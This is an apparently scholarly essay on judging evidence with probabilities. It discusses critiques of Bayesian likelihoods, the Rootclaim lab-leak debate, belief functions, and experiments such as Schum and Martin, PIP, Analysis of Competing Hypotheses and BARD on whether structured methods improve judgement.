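Critics have emphasised different parts of this argument. The law professor Laurence Tribe attacked "trial by mathematics" in 1971, after two other scholars had proposed using Bayes's theorem to help jurors interpret statistical evidence. He worried that jurors would give numerical evidence too much weight compared with evidence that nobody could quantify. L. Jonathan Cohen, whose way of testing generalisations Schum adapted, came closest to the first premise when he argued in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) that the support a court needs comes in grades that people can rank but cannot add or multiply. More recently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo have worried that people assign degrees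 of belief arbitrarily, constrained only by the axioms of probability.

The first premise is too strong, because the engineer's reasons rule out some values of f as well as ranking it. Hardly anyone would think that a technician with a grudge invents a failure after nine out of ten passed tests, or that the grudge makes no difference. The reasons therefore support a rough range for f.

The second premise holds for point values. The wheel produces a single number partly because the analyst keeps asking until there is one. The engineer might clearly prefer to bet on the technician when less than 20% of the wheel is orange and on the wheel when more than 50% is, but have no firm preference in between, and recording 0.3 would hide that range.

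Errors compound most when they run in the same direction. If an analyst multiplies five likelihood ratios and each is twice what it should be, the product is 32 times too high. If each is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the typical error is a factor of about five. Shared errors are therefore the greater danger. An analyst who trusts witnesses too much, for example, will make the same mistake at every step. Wright and colleagues similarly warn that recombining judgements that share a systematic error magnifies that error.

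**The numbers are open to challenge.** Someone who says f is 0.3 commits to more than someone who says only that the technician is "not very reliable", because the number has a consequence about lying on 2/9 of the relevant occasions, which a colleague can dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that degrees of belief should reflect a conscientious assessment of the evidence, which makes them less arbitrary than the critics suggest. This answers the charge that numbers are beyond criticism. But if two careful people choose 0.2 and 0.4, they may have no further reasons to offer each other, and being able to challenge the numbers then doesn't help.

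**Sensitivity analysis shows which numbers matter.** Renooij describes a procedure in which experts give rough probabilities, the analyst finds the ones that affect the answer most, and only those are refined. Telling the experts this in advance may reassure them that their first answers needn't be perfect. With the other inputs fixed, a delay is less probable than not if f is above 0.18, so the plant analyst needs to know only whether f is above that value.

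**Ranges can replace points.** This is the best reply to the second premise. The theory of imprecise probability represents a person's belief by a whole set of probabilities, and a range is the simplest kind of set. Suppose the analyst allows every input except the prior to vary:

| Input | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a failed test if the plant is late | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Probability of a failed test if it is on time | 0.05 | 0.15 |
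| Hit rate, h | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| False-positive rate, f | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The likelihood ratio of the report is then between 1.3 and 3.7, and the probability of a delay is between 30% and 55%. The analyst can no longer say which outcome is more probable, although f alone would have been enough to decide.

That answer is more honest but less useful. Suppose a customer could buy backup supplies for $40,000 and would lose $100,000 if the plant opened late without them. The purchase is worthwhile on average if the probability of a delay is above 40%, but the range includes values on both sides of 40%. The customer needs another rule, such as preparing for the worst case, or has to pay for more information.

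Ranges also cause a problem for an analyst who knows nothing about how often plants are late. The analyst might start with every probability between 0 and 1, but multiplying all possible odds by a likelihood ratio of 4, or of 4,000, gives all possible odds again. The analyst can't learn anything by this method without first ruling out some extreme values.

People also choose the ends of a range badly. O'Hagan reports that when people gave ranges they were 95% certain contained the true value, as few as 65% of the ranges did in some studies. In a small experiment of his own, he asked people how long a Friday taxi journey to Heathrow might take. Some first gave a time they were 95% sure the journey would not exceed, and others first gave a time they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. Both groups gave about 90 minutes on average. People seem to have a rough idea of "very likely" that doesn't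 change much with the exact percentage, so even "f is between 0.2 and 0.5" may be too precise.

### The Rootclaim debate

The objection matters most when people use the same evidence and method but get very different results. This happened in a 2024 debate about the origin of COVID-19. Rootclaim, a project founded by the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf to apply Bayes's rule to disputed questions, had concluded that the virus probably leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on Rootclaim's conclusions, and Peter Miller, a programmer who had studied the question in his spare time, accepted. Miller argued for zoonosis, meaning that the virus passed naturally from animals to people.

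*Practically-A-Book Review*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the debate. The two sides argued for 15 hours in front of two judges they had both approved: Will van Treuren, who had a background in microbiology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, who had worked in mathematical virology. Both judges decided in favor of zoonosis. The debaters, the judges, Alexander and another viewer, Daniel Filan, all produced Bayesian calculations, so their ratios can be compared item by item.

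The table shows two of the most important items: the first confirmed cases were at the Huanan Seafood Market, where traders sold live wild animals, and the virus's genome has a short insertion that helps it infect human cells. The last column shows how each person's final odds change if they use Wilf's ratio for the market and keep all their other numbers.

| Person | Market cases: ratio for zoonosis | Insertion: ratio for a leak | Final odds | Final odds with Wilf's market ratio |
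|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilf | 2 | 20 | 530 to 1 for a leak | 530 to 1 for a leak |
| Alexander | 500 | 50 | 17 to 1 for zoonosis | 15 to 1 for a leak |
| Filan | 330 | 24 | 25 to 1 for zoonosis | 7 to 1 for a leak |
| Van Treuren | 1,000 | 25 | 285 to 1 for zoonosis | 1.8 to 1 for a leak |
| Stansifer | 2,000 | 20 | 1,300 to 1 for zoonosis | 1.3 to 1 for zoonosis |
| Miller | 4,000 | 5 | 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 for zoonosis | 2 × 10¹⁷ to 1 for zoonosis |

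Miller's final figure isn't a fair measure of his opinion. He described himself as "90%+" convinced, and Alexander apologised in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* for presenting the figure as his view. During the debate, Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to 1, before any allowance for human error, and Miller had answered with absurd odds of his own. Alexander later let Wilf substitute more cautious figures but left Miller's as they were. Even without Miller's figure, the final odds differ by a factor of about 700,000.

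Miller calculated his ratio of 4,000 for the market cases from two probabilities. He put the probability that a natural outbreak in Wuhan would start at this market at 0.4, because seven of the city's 17 shops selling wildlife were there. If the virus had leaked, he put the probability at about 1 in 10,000, because he thought the first cluster could have appeared anywhere and about that share of residents worked at the market. The second probability depends on the generalisation that a leaked virus is no more likely to surface in one workplace than another.

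Wilf rejected that generalisation. He argued that a busy seafood market with many wet surfaces is where a few infections would be likely to become a noticeable outbreak, wherever the virus came from. He also thought that natural outbreaks were less likely to start at markets than Miller assumed. The two men drew different arguments from the same fact, and their ratios differed by a factor of 2,000. The other four people's ratios were all much closer to Miller's and within a factor of six of one another. Most of the disagreement about this item therefore came from the choice of argument, not from the difficulty of putting a number on an agreed one.

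Wilf supported his argument with later outbreaks at seafood markets in countries that had had no cases for a while. Alexander replied that investigators had traced most of these to imported frozen products or migrant workers. In Beijing, for example, they found the virus on packaged salmon from a market stall's supplier. This evidence bears on whether markets amplify infections in general or merely receive them from abroad. The debaters also disagreed about whether doctors had looked for early cases mainly among people connected with the market. If they had, a cluster there would be less surprising under either hypothesis. Ancillary evidence ought to help resolve factual disputes like these, but fifteen hours of discussion did not resolve them to both sides' satisfaction.

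Wilf and Miller also treated extreme values differently. Wilf argued that a ratio should allow for the possibility that the whole argument behind it is wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Miller's generalisation is wrong, and that in that case a leaked virus has a 5% probability of surfacing first at the market. The probability of the market cases after a leak is then 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.005, and the ratio drops from 4,000 to 79. Alexander accepted the principle. He found Wilf's specific criticisms unconvincing, but recognised that this didn't make him 10,000 to 1 sure they were wrong.

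Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, complained that his caution had put him at a disadvantage. He had avoided using extreme probabilities that favoured a leak, and thought the judges had taken something like an average of his cautious numbers and Miller's extreme ones. For the insertion, he said he could have argued for one in a million but used 1 in 20. Stansifer's ratio for the insertion was also 20, but this match is misleading if Wilf's figure included a large discount for error and Stansifer's didn't. Comparing two people's likelihood ratios therefore requires checking whether both made the same allowance for error.

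Too much caution also leads to bad estimates. Alexander imagines someone who lists 100 reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow and, out of humility, is only 99% sure that each is false. If the reasons are independent, that person gives the sun only a 37% chance of rising.

Miller multiplied about twenty stages on his slide of extreme odds, which illustrates the objection's third premise. He gave odds of 1 in 10 that laboratory scientists would choose an unusual version of the insertion and 1 in 20 that they would add a further odd feature, which multiply to 1 in 200. But Alexander points out that scientists who do one strange thing may have a reason to do another, so the two choices are not independent. A flat list of ratios has no place to record this dependence, which a network would show with an arrow.

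Wilf proposed a check on extreme ratios. If a hypothesis is false, the probability of finding evidence that favours it by 10,000 to 1 or more is at most 1 in 10,000. Someone who assigns ratios that large to evidence on both sides must therefore believe that a very rare coincidence occurred, whichever hypothesis is true. Often, an error in one of the ratios is more probable. The check is weaker when people have searched through many features of a case, since a few coincidences will turn up by chance.

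The judges put limited trust in the calculations. Stansifer wrote about 30,000 words of reasons and then added a Bayesian estimate, mainly because he had criticised Rootclaim's. Van Treuren thought such methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity". That seems a fair description here, because the numbers showed that the market ratio mattered far more than most of the other items, but the two sides still disagreed.

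Later analyses show that the hypotheses themselves can cause disagreement. The economist Andrew Levin, in *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, multiplied ratios of 2.3, 20, 27 and 12 to get odds of 14,900 to 1 for a lab leak. Asked whether this should convince a sensible person, the statistician Andrew Gelman replied in *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025) that he didn't know. He saw the likelihoods as a bigger difficulty than the priors, because people have to choose what counts as data and because "lab leak" and "wet-market leak" each cover many possibilities. The likelihood for such a composite hypothesis is an average over its versions, weighted by how probable each version is.

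Weissman (2026), in *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses*, also favours a laboratory origin but thinks it unfair to compare it only with a natural outbreak at the market, since he considers other natural routes more plausible. He observes that a few extreme ratios cause most of the variation between published analyses. To allow for doubt about his prior odds, he averages the final probability over a wide range of them. Early in his calculation, this reduces the odds in favour of a leak from about 11:1 to about 5:1. Averaging the odds instead would have made the result more extreme, when allowing for uncertainty should make it less so.

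### How much evidence a probability rests on

Even a well-chosen probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Suppose one analyst knows nothing about the technician and uses an f of 0.1 because most technicians are fairly reliable. Another has interviewed six colleagues and checked the site records. She found some reasons to raise f and others to lower it, and also settled on 0.1. Both get a likelihood ratio of 4.1 and a 58% probability of a delay.

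The economist John Maynard Keynes discussed this difference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) as a difference in the weight of arguments, meaning roughly how much relevant evidence an argument rests on, whichever way that evidence points. In his example, one urn contains black and white balls in equal numbers, and another contains them in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half for both urns, but the argument for that probability has more weight for the first urn. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but on Keynes's account it always adds weight.

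For the technician's report, we can use weight to decide which analyst should keep investigating. The first analyst could discover a grudge and lower the estimate to 42%, or discover that the technician loses a bonus for reporting bad news and raise it to 66%. The second has already looked for such things, so a single discovery is less likely to change the estimate much. Haack is similarly concerned with how much of the relevant evidence a conclusion includes.

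Keynes didn't supply a general way to measure weight, and the concept includes no rule for deciding when an analyst has enough evidence. It is also harder to apply if weight means the share of the relevant evidence that someone has considered. Learning that the site has a second, identical machine adds to the evidence but raises new questions about which machine the technician was watching. The analyst then knows more but may have considered a smaller share of the relevant evidence.

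**Cohen's Baconian probability.** Cohen named his alternative after Francis Bacon, who wanted scientists to test generalisations by looking for exceptions. In a simplified version, the analyst lists the relevant tests in order of importance, and the grade of a generalisation is the number it passes before it first fails or the answers run out. For the generalisation that technicians report test results correctly, the list might be:

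1. Did the technician watch the test?
2. Is the technician free of any motive to lie?
3. Has the technician told everyone the same story?
4. Did the technician have an open mind before the test?
5. Was the display easy to read?

A technician who passes all five tests has a grade of 5 out of 5. If the analyst has good answers to the first two questions about another technician and none to the rest, that technician's grade is 2 out of 5, even if both seem to deserve an f of 0.1. The grade therefore reflects unanswered questions, which a probability doesn't. Our technician passes the first test but fails the second because of the grudge, so the grade is 1 out of 5. The analyst could then test a narrower generalisation, such as that technicians with a grudge still report correctly when an automatic log would expose a lie.

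Cohen's grades follow different rules from ordinary probabilities. With no evidence, "the equipment failed" and "the equipment passed" can both have a grade of zero, whereas their probabilities must add up to 1. The grade of two claims together is the lower of their separate grades, so joining two well-supported claims doesn't weaken them. This avoids a problem with probabilities, where two claims that are each 60% probable can be only 36% probable together. But a story with fifty moderately supported steps then gets the same grade as a story with one, which seems too high for the longer story.

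More seriously, a grade can't go into Bayes's rule, because 1 out of 5 doesn't mean a probability of 20%. The analyst also has to judge what order to put the tests in. If the motive test had come last, the same grudge would have resulted in a grade of 4.

**Shafer's belief functions.** In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976), Glenn Shafer allowed a person to leave some belief uncommitted. Suppose the analyst is 60% sure that the technician is reliable on this occasion, and thinks an unreliable technician's report would be no evidence either way. The report then gives a degree of belief of 0.6 that the equipment failed and 0 that it passed, with the remaining 0.4 uncommitted. The grudge lowers the 0.6, but it isn't evidence that the equipment passed.

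Shafer combined evidence by a rule he took from the statistician Arthur Dempster. Suppose the site manager is also 60% likely to be reliable, independently of the technician. If both report a failure, their reports support it unless both are unreliable, so the degree of belief in a failure is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. If the manager reports that the equipment passed, they can't both be reliable. Dempster's rule removes that possibility and rescales the rest:

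| Who is reliable | Probability before comparing the reports | After removing the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.36 | 0 |
| Only the technician | 0.24 | 0.375 |
| Only the manager | 0.24 | 0.375 |
| Neither | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The analyst then has a degree of belief of 0.375 in a failure and 0.375 in a pass, with 0.25 uncommitted. With no reports, all of the belief would be uncommitted. Assigning a probability of one half in both situations would not distinguish conflicting evidence from no evidence.

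The method still needs numbers, though. The 0.6 needs justifying as much as f did, and the engineer would have to get it from the same reasons about access and grudges. The rule for combining reports also requires them to be independent, so if they relied on the same faulty display, the result would be as misleading as in a Bayesian calculation.

A belief function can also leave out how rare an event is. If only one test in a hundred fails, most reports of failure from a doubtful source will be false, but the technician's report alone still gives a degree of belief of 0.6 in a failure. The analyst can add the 1% as further evidence. Dempster's rule then gives a failure a probability of only 2.5%, with no belief left uncommitted. Bayes's rule gives the same answer if a report of failure is 2.5 times as probable after a failure as after a pass. An analyst with a usable prior therefore needs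 h/f again, and belief functions are most useful when there is no such prior.

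## Experiments on whether structure improves judgement

An analyst who replaces one guess with eight narrower judgements hopes to get a better probability. "Better" could mean more consistent, better calibrated or more accurate, and improving one of these doesn't guarantee improving the others. Consistent judgements are coherent and agree with one another, and calibrated ones match frequencies. Accurate judgements are close to the truth, which may be what happened or a probability an experimenter can calculate.

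Suppose 25 of 100 plants open late. An analyst who gives every plant a 25% probability of delay is consistent and perfectly calibrated, but doesn't distinguish the late plants from the punctual ones. A second analyst gives 80% to the plants that turn out late and 10% to the rest. The second analyst is less well calibrated, since all the plants given 80% open late, but far more accurate. If a late opening counts as 1 and a punctual one as 0, the average squared error is 0.0175 for the second analyst and 0.1875 for the first.

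### Judging the same evidence in three ways

Schum and Martin tested consistency in the experiment they describe in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*. Twenty students at Rice University, none of whom had taken a college course in probability, read written testimony in 12 invented criminal cases. Each case had four to six blocks of evidence. A block contained one main witness's testimony and some ancillary evidence about it, such as facts about the witness's credibility or the results of cross-examination. The students didn't have to decide whether anyone was guilty, only how strongly the evidence favoured guilt or innocence. Over five and a half weeks they judged every case in three ways, which the laws of probability treat as equivalent:

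- Whole case: the student gave one likelihood ratio for all the evidence together. An answer of "G-10" meant that the evidence was ten times as probable if the defendant was guilty.
- Witness by witness: the student gave a likelihood ratio for each main witness, with a reminder to consider any earlier testimony on the same matter. A computer multiplied the ratios.
- Step by step: the student judged the separate probabilities in each chain of reasoning, such as how probable the testimony was if the defendant was at the scene and guilty. Each student gave 332 of these, and a computer combined them with formulas like the one for the technician's report.

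With 20 students and 12 cases, any two methods could be compared 240 times. The last column of the table shows how far apart the two ratios typically were when both favoured the same side.

| Methods compared | Both favoured the same side | Typical factor between the ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Whole case and witness by witness | 132 (55%) | 2.5 |
| Whole case and step by step | 156 (65%) | 4.3 |
| Witness by witness and step by step | 183 (76%) | 4.1 |

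All three methods favoured the same side only 117 times, or 49%, so the students' overall impressions were a poor guide to what their detailed judgements implied. The ratios grew as the questions became narrower. Where the evidence favoured guilt, the median ratio was 2 for whole cases, 5 witness by witness and 10 step by step. Schum and Martin suggest that people judging a whole case may overlook or discard some of the evidence, or may be reluctant to give large numbers.

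The clearest errors appeared when students gave a single ratio for each witness. The cases included six pairs of apparently equally credible witnesses who contradicted each other, and students judged the second witness in these pairs 120 times. In 57 of these judgements (48%), the student either gave the second witness no weight or counted the testimony in favour of the side it contradicted. In all 57, the student's step-by-step answers correctly implied that the testimony counted against that side.

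Students also double-counted. To measure this, Schum and Martin calculated the slope of the second witness's ratio against the first's across the 20 students. A slope of 1 means the second witness got about the same weight as the first, and a slope near 0 means the second added little. The table has four pairs of each kind.

| Second testimony | Slope, witness by witness | Slope, step by step |
|---|---|---|
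| Reports the same event as the first | 0.84 to 1.16 | 0.17 to 0.66 |
| Reports a different event that the first made probable | 0.78 to 1.11 | 0.19 to 0.27 |

Schum and Martin stress that the students' own detailed probabilities brought out the redundancy, but the formula also helped. The students judged how far to trust each witness, and the computer calculated what those judgements implied for the two together. Anyone who thinks the technician fairly credible will therefore get a smaller ratio for the site manager's matching report, even without having thought about redundancy.

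In six pairs of testimonies, Schum and Martin had meant the first to strengthen the second, but students gave both about the same weight whether or not they were asked step-by-step questions. The researchers concluded that their invented evidence had not seemed synergistic.

The students also agreed more with one another when they judged smaller pieces. On a scale where 1 means that everybody ranked the 12 cases in the same order, agreement was 0.17 for whole cases, 0.54 witness by witness and 0.29 step by step. Some of the witness-by-witness agreement may have come from a shared mistake, because nearly all the students double-counted in the same way when they used that method.

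None of these results shows that step-by-step judgements were more accurate. Schum and Martin acknowledge that evidence about one-off events has no correct weight to compare with a person's answer. The median of 10 might have reflected force in the evidence that people missed when they answered 2, or it might have been too high.

### Leaving the arithmetic to a computer

Other researchers had already tried dividing the work between people and machines. Edwards, Phillips and colleagues (1968), in *Probabilistic information processing systems*, described a system called PIP, in which people estimate a likelihood ratio for each item of evidence and a computer combines the ratios by Bayes's rule. (This is the psychologist Ward Edwards, not the Edwards who wrote about Fisher's terminology.)

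They had good reason to distrust people's unaided arithmetic. Phillips and Edwards had shown people poker chips drawn from a bag that held either 60% blue chips and 40% red or the reverse. When one colour was 25 chips ahead, the probability that the bag held mostly that colour was above 99.99%, but people said 80% to 90%. Psychologists call it conservatism when people change their beliefs less than the evidence warrants.

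*Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966) gives the full account of the main PIP experiment. The 34 participants were students who had learned the history of an imaginary world of 1975 and passed a difficult exam on it. They worked through 18 scenarios, each with 60 reports from radar, satellites and spies, and compared five possible wars with continued peace. The PIP group judged likelihood ratios for each report. The other groups kept a running opinion in their heads and expressed it as odds, as probabilities, or as a fair price for insurance against each war. All of them started from odds of 5 to 1 in favour of peace.

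The groups usually agreed about which wars the evidence favoured, and the correlations between PIP's final odds and those of the others were above 0.85. But PIP's odds moved much further:

| PIP | Running odds | Running probabilities | Insurance prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 for war | 4.0 to 1 for war | 4.6 to 1 for war | 1.9 to 1 for war |
| Even | 1.7 to 1 for peace | 1.3 to 1 for peace | 1.9 to 1 for peace |
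| 99 to 1 for peace | 11.9 to 1 for peace | 7.7 to 1 for peace | 6.6 to 1 for peace |

Edwards called PIP at least twice as efficient as its nearest competitor, meaning that it drew more certainty from the same reports. More certainty is an improvement only if the evidence justifies it, and nobody could calculate the correct odds of war in an imaginary world. In a smaller laboratory experiment that had a correct answer, PIP did far better than asking people for running odds. Its results were roughly comparable with the correct ones, sometimes more extreme and sometimes less. This is evidence that PIP was more accurate, though in a task where the experimenters knew how the data arose.

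The main experiment also avoided the problem that caused double-counting in Schum and Martin's study. Edwards wanted successive reports to be largely unrelated, so that multiplying their ratios would be legitimate. An intelligence service whose spies repeat one another would double-count evidence if it multiplied the ratios.

The researchers first tried to judge the probability of each report under each hypothesis, but couldn't, because irrelevant detail affected the answer so much. For example, a report that a cake at a diplomatic reception had candied flowers is more probable than a report that it had candied edelweiss, whether or not war is coming. Judging the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities for the same report avoids this difficulty, because the extra detail lowers both probabilities by the same factor. An analyst can reasonably ask for the technician's hit rate and false-positive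 rate as separate probabilities, since "reports a failure" is a broad category, but for the exact wording of the technician's email, only the ratio would make sense.

### Coherence without better calibration

Wright and colleagues review research in which people judge simple probabilities and someone combines them using the laws of probability. For example, to find the chance of drawing two aces in a row from a pack, a person can judge the chance of the first ace and then the chance of a second, and multiply the two with a calculator. This makes the final probabilities more coherent, but little research has examined whether it makes them better calibrated.

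The evidence they found was discouraging. In a 1988 forecasting study, Wright and colleagues asked people how likely combinations of events were, such as two things both happening. Probabilities calculated from the forecasters' simpler judgements were no better calibrated than their direct answers. The coherence of people's probabilities also did not correlate significantly with their calibration. A 1994 study that included judgements about snooker also found no relation between the two.

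Their main explanation is that if the simple judgements share a bias, recombining them preserves it and can magnify it. A second possibility is that the researchers divided the problems in ways that didn't suit the forecasters, so the supposedly simple questions were no easier. Wright and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging people to break a problem down in the way they prefer.

These studies tested forecasts of combined events, not likelihood ratios for testimony, so they don't show that Schum's formulas fail to improve calibration. But they do undermine the inference that numbers are accurate once they have been made consistent with each other.

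The later paper *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) cites a study in which measures of coherence and forecasting accuracy were positively correlated, and several others in which researchers improved accuracy by using differences in people's coherence. These results are compatible with the finding that recombination didn't help. People who reason carefully may be both more coherent and more accurate, but making a careless person's numbers coherent doesn't give that person better information.

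### When experts learn to judge well

Expertise alone doesn't produce good calibration. Wright and colleagues list studies that found good calibration in bridge players, people forecasting interest rates and, most strikingly, weather forecasters, and others that found poor calibration in clinical psychologists and judges of maize. They propose that skilled people can give valid probabilities under favourable conditions, but that three kinds of problem prevent them from doing so. The task may be hard to learn from, the person may know too little about the subject or about probability, or the questions may ask for answers in an unfamiliar form, such as odds from someone who never bets.

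Weather forecasters have few of these problems. They have plenty of data, including the output of statistical models, and they practise putting numbers on their uncertainty. They soon find out whether it rained, and their forecasts don't affect the weather. For some kinds of weather, forecasters at the US National Weather Service were more accurate than the statistical techniques then available.

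Practice doesn't help people who ignore the results. In one study, blackjack dealers saw thousands of hands a week but were no better than other people at judging how often certain hands occur. The researchers thought the dealers had no motive to pay attention. Feedback can also mislead. Wright and colleagues repeat an example from the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, in which a busy waiter gives poor service to customers who look like bad tippers. Those customers leave bad tips, which seems to confirm the waiter's judgement, but the poor service may have caused the bad tips.

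The same thing could happen at the plant if managers reinspect the equipment only when the technician reports a failure. They would learn how many of those reports were true, but they wouldn't discover the failures that the technician missed, so they couldn't learn the hit rate. To improve at judging such rates, an analyst would have to find out what happened in a sample of all tests, including the ones that nobody questioned.

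### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have their own methods for structuring arguments, such as Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer of the CIA devised. An analyst draws a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, rates the credibility and relevance of each item of evidence, then rates how consistent it is with each hypothesis. Only "inconsistent" and "very inconsistent" ratings count towards the totals, because Heuer held that evidence can refute a hypothesis but not confirm it. The hypothesis with the least inconsistency ranks as the most probable.

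Karvetski and Mandel tested whether this makes probabilities more coherent. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and gave them six cases in which a suspect had painted graffiti and was either a gang member or a street artist. Each case had a background check and claims from two informants. The informants had official grades for their reliability and the credibility of their information, from "completely reliable" to "reliability cannot be judged". Before seeing the cases, participants gave the probability they attached to each grade and to words such as "likely". The researchers could then use Bayes's rule to calculate what each person's own answers implied.

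For example, suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75%, and gives top-rated informants a 95% chance of being right and informants of unknown reliability a 55% chance. According to the background check, the suspect is likely to be a street artist. An informant of unknown reliability agrees, but a top-rated informant says the suspect is a gang member. Bayes's rule then gives an 84% probability that the suspect is a gang member.

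Half of the experiment's comparison was a control group that judged the probabilities without any set technique. The group using Heuer's method did no better on any measure:

- When asked which hypothesis they would recommend, participants chose the one they had called more probable about 74% of the time, with no significant difference between the groups.
- The probabilities of "gang member" and "street artist" should add up to 100%. They averaged between 113% and 121%, depending on how strong the evidence was, and the technique made no difference.
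- Some cases were mirror images, with the same evidence pointing the other way. Answers that should have matched differed by an average of 22 percentage points with the technique and 18 without it, a small gap that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.
- Both groups were conservative. After correcting for totals above 100%, their answers were on average 13 points away from 50%, when their own earlier estimates implied 33.

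People using the technique also gave weight to worthless evidence. A claim they considered no better than a coin toss had about 30% as much effect on their ratings as one they considered certain. The researchers didn't collect such ratings from the control group, which might have made the same mistake.

This experiment measured coherence, not accuracy, but Karvetski and Mandel also summarise earlier trials in which the tasks had correct answers. In a 2018 trial, intelligence analysts who used the technique were less coherent and marginally less accurate than analysts who didn't. In another, the averaged judgements of mock analysts were less accurate after they used it than before.

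These results count against the idea that any structure is better than none. They count less against Schum's method, because Heuer's lacks the features that make Schum's calculations work. Heuer's method leaves unclear whether "consistent" refers to the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis or the reverse, and it has no way to handle overlapping evidence. In one trial, users rated two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, and did so more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. Ignoring consistent evidence also loses information. Five independent items that each have a probability of 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.45 under the other have a combined likelihood ratio of 32, but an analyst who rates each of them "consistent" with both hypotheses gives them no weight.

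Simpler ways of helping people consider a rival hypothesis may work better. Williams and Mandel (2007), in *Do Evaluation Frames Improve the Quality of Conditional Probability Judgment?*, showed 40 students sets of 20 medical records and asked questions such as how likely an illness was when a virus was present. Half of the students got questions that included the rival outcome, such as "how likely is the illness to be present rather than absent?" Their probabilities for opposite outcomes added up to 96% on average, compared with 89% for the others. Their answers were also closer to the true frequencies in the records, but the design tied these two measures together, so the gain in accuracy isn't separate evidence that the wording helps. An analyst could still easily use the same wording, by asking how likely the technician is to report a failure rather than a pass if the equipment passed.

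Training in probability has helped too. According to Karvetski and Mandel, intelligence analysts in a 2015 study gave probabilities for two hypotheses and then chose between them. The share who consistently chose the hypothesis they had called more probable rose from 53% to 83% after a short lesson in Bayesian reasoning with tree diagrams.

### Bayesian networks in groups

The strongest evidence of greater accuracy comes from BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi), software for building Bayesian networks in groups. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded its development. Each member first works alone on the variables, arrows and probabilities, then sees the others' work and can revise their own. This follows the Delphi method, in which people exchange opinions anonymously to reduce the influence of powerful or dogmatic members. A facilitator helps the group write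 a report, using a template that prompts for things people often leave out.

IARPA's trial failed because too many volunteers dropped out. Korb, Nyberg and colleagues then ran a trial with paid participants, reported in *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020). They assigned 198 people to 25 BARD teams and 58 people to work alone with Google's office software. Over five weeks, everyone worked on three problems with correct answers. One required people to combine evidence from sources whose errors were related, as with two medical tests of the same type. Another tested whether people would lower the probability of one cause after learning that a different cause had produced the effect. The people working alone also learned pen-and-paper methods that could solve all three problems.

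Markers gave points for correct probabilities and for observations that a good justification should include. The average BARD team outscored the average individual on every problem, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations of the individuals' scores. If those scores followed a bell curve, the smallest difference would put the average team above about 92% of people working alone.

The comparison mixes the effect of the network with the effect of working in a group. Each team had about five active members and submitted one report. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five randomly chosen people will score about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean on average, so a team that always recognised its best report would gain that much without any software. Facilitators submitted most of the reports, and the researchers had given that role to the willing member with the highest score on an entry quiz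 that included probability questions. About half of the participants in each condition had dropped out by the end.

An earlier trial avoids the group problem. Korb and colleagues report that individuals working alone with BARD scored 0.8 standard deviations higher than individuals who had a word processor and general advice on critical thinking. The difference was 1.4 standard deviations for the answers alone, without the justifications. Building a network therefore seems to help people get the right answer to problems of this kind.

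But the problems supplied the probabilities, so participants never had to decide whether a grudge makes f 0.2 or 0.4. They had to work out how the propositions depended on one another and let the software calculate. Like the small PIP experiment, the trials support using software to combine likelihoods. They leave open whether drawing a network helps people judge each likelihood better.

Argument maps, which show an argument's logical structure without probabilities, have less direct support. Korb and colleagues cite a 2007 meta-analysis in which university courses that used them for a semester improved students' critical-thinking scores by at most about 0.6 standard deviations more than other courses. Critical-thinking scores do not measure calibration or forecast accuracy. The 1997 test of knowledge maps did not measure accuracy either, only information.

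Another way to use a group is to correct people's judgements after they have made them. Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) collected probability judgements from 376 people online to infer which propositions were true. They started from the observations that individuals are imperfectly calibrated and that discussion can amplify errors and polarise opinion. If pooling improves accuracy, it does so without anyone setting out an argument. A fair test of charts in groups would therefore need a comparison group whose members only pool their probabilities.

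### The missing test of ancillary evidence

Schum's central claim is that ancillary evidence gives people grounds for judging likelihoods. Schum and Martin put ancillary evidence in every block of testimony, but all their students saw the same facts about each witness, so the experiment can't show whether those facts improved the students' probabilities, or even changed them.

Karvetski and Mandel came closer, because their informants' grades varied from case to case. Participants clearly understood the grades in isolation. They typically put the chance of being right above 90% for a top-rated informant, and much lower for one whose reliability nobody could judge. Yet their final answers moved much less than these estimates implied. They may have failed to combine the evidence properly or, as the researchers acknowledge, interpreted the grades differently once they saw them in a case.

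A grade is also the result of somebody else's judgement, whereas the analyst at the plant has to work out how a grudge, a dark hall or a lost bonus affects h and f. To test that skill, researchers could film staged events and have witnesses report them, including some who watched from too far away and some who were offered a payment for lying. The researchers would then know how often each kind of witness was right. Some participants would see only the testimony, and others would also learn about the distance and the payments. Half of each group would write out the steps from the testimony to the event before giving any numbers. The researchers could compare everyone's h and f with the witnesses' real rates to find out separately whether the ancillary facts helped, whether the written argument helped, and whether people needed both.

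## Applying the method to forecasts

The evidence for a forecast consists of reports about the present, such as the technician's report of a failed test. A witness to the South Braintree robbery could say that he saw Sacco fire, but nobody can have seen the plant miss an opening date that is still months away. To infer the outcome from these reports, the analyst needs a generalisation about how such situations develop.

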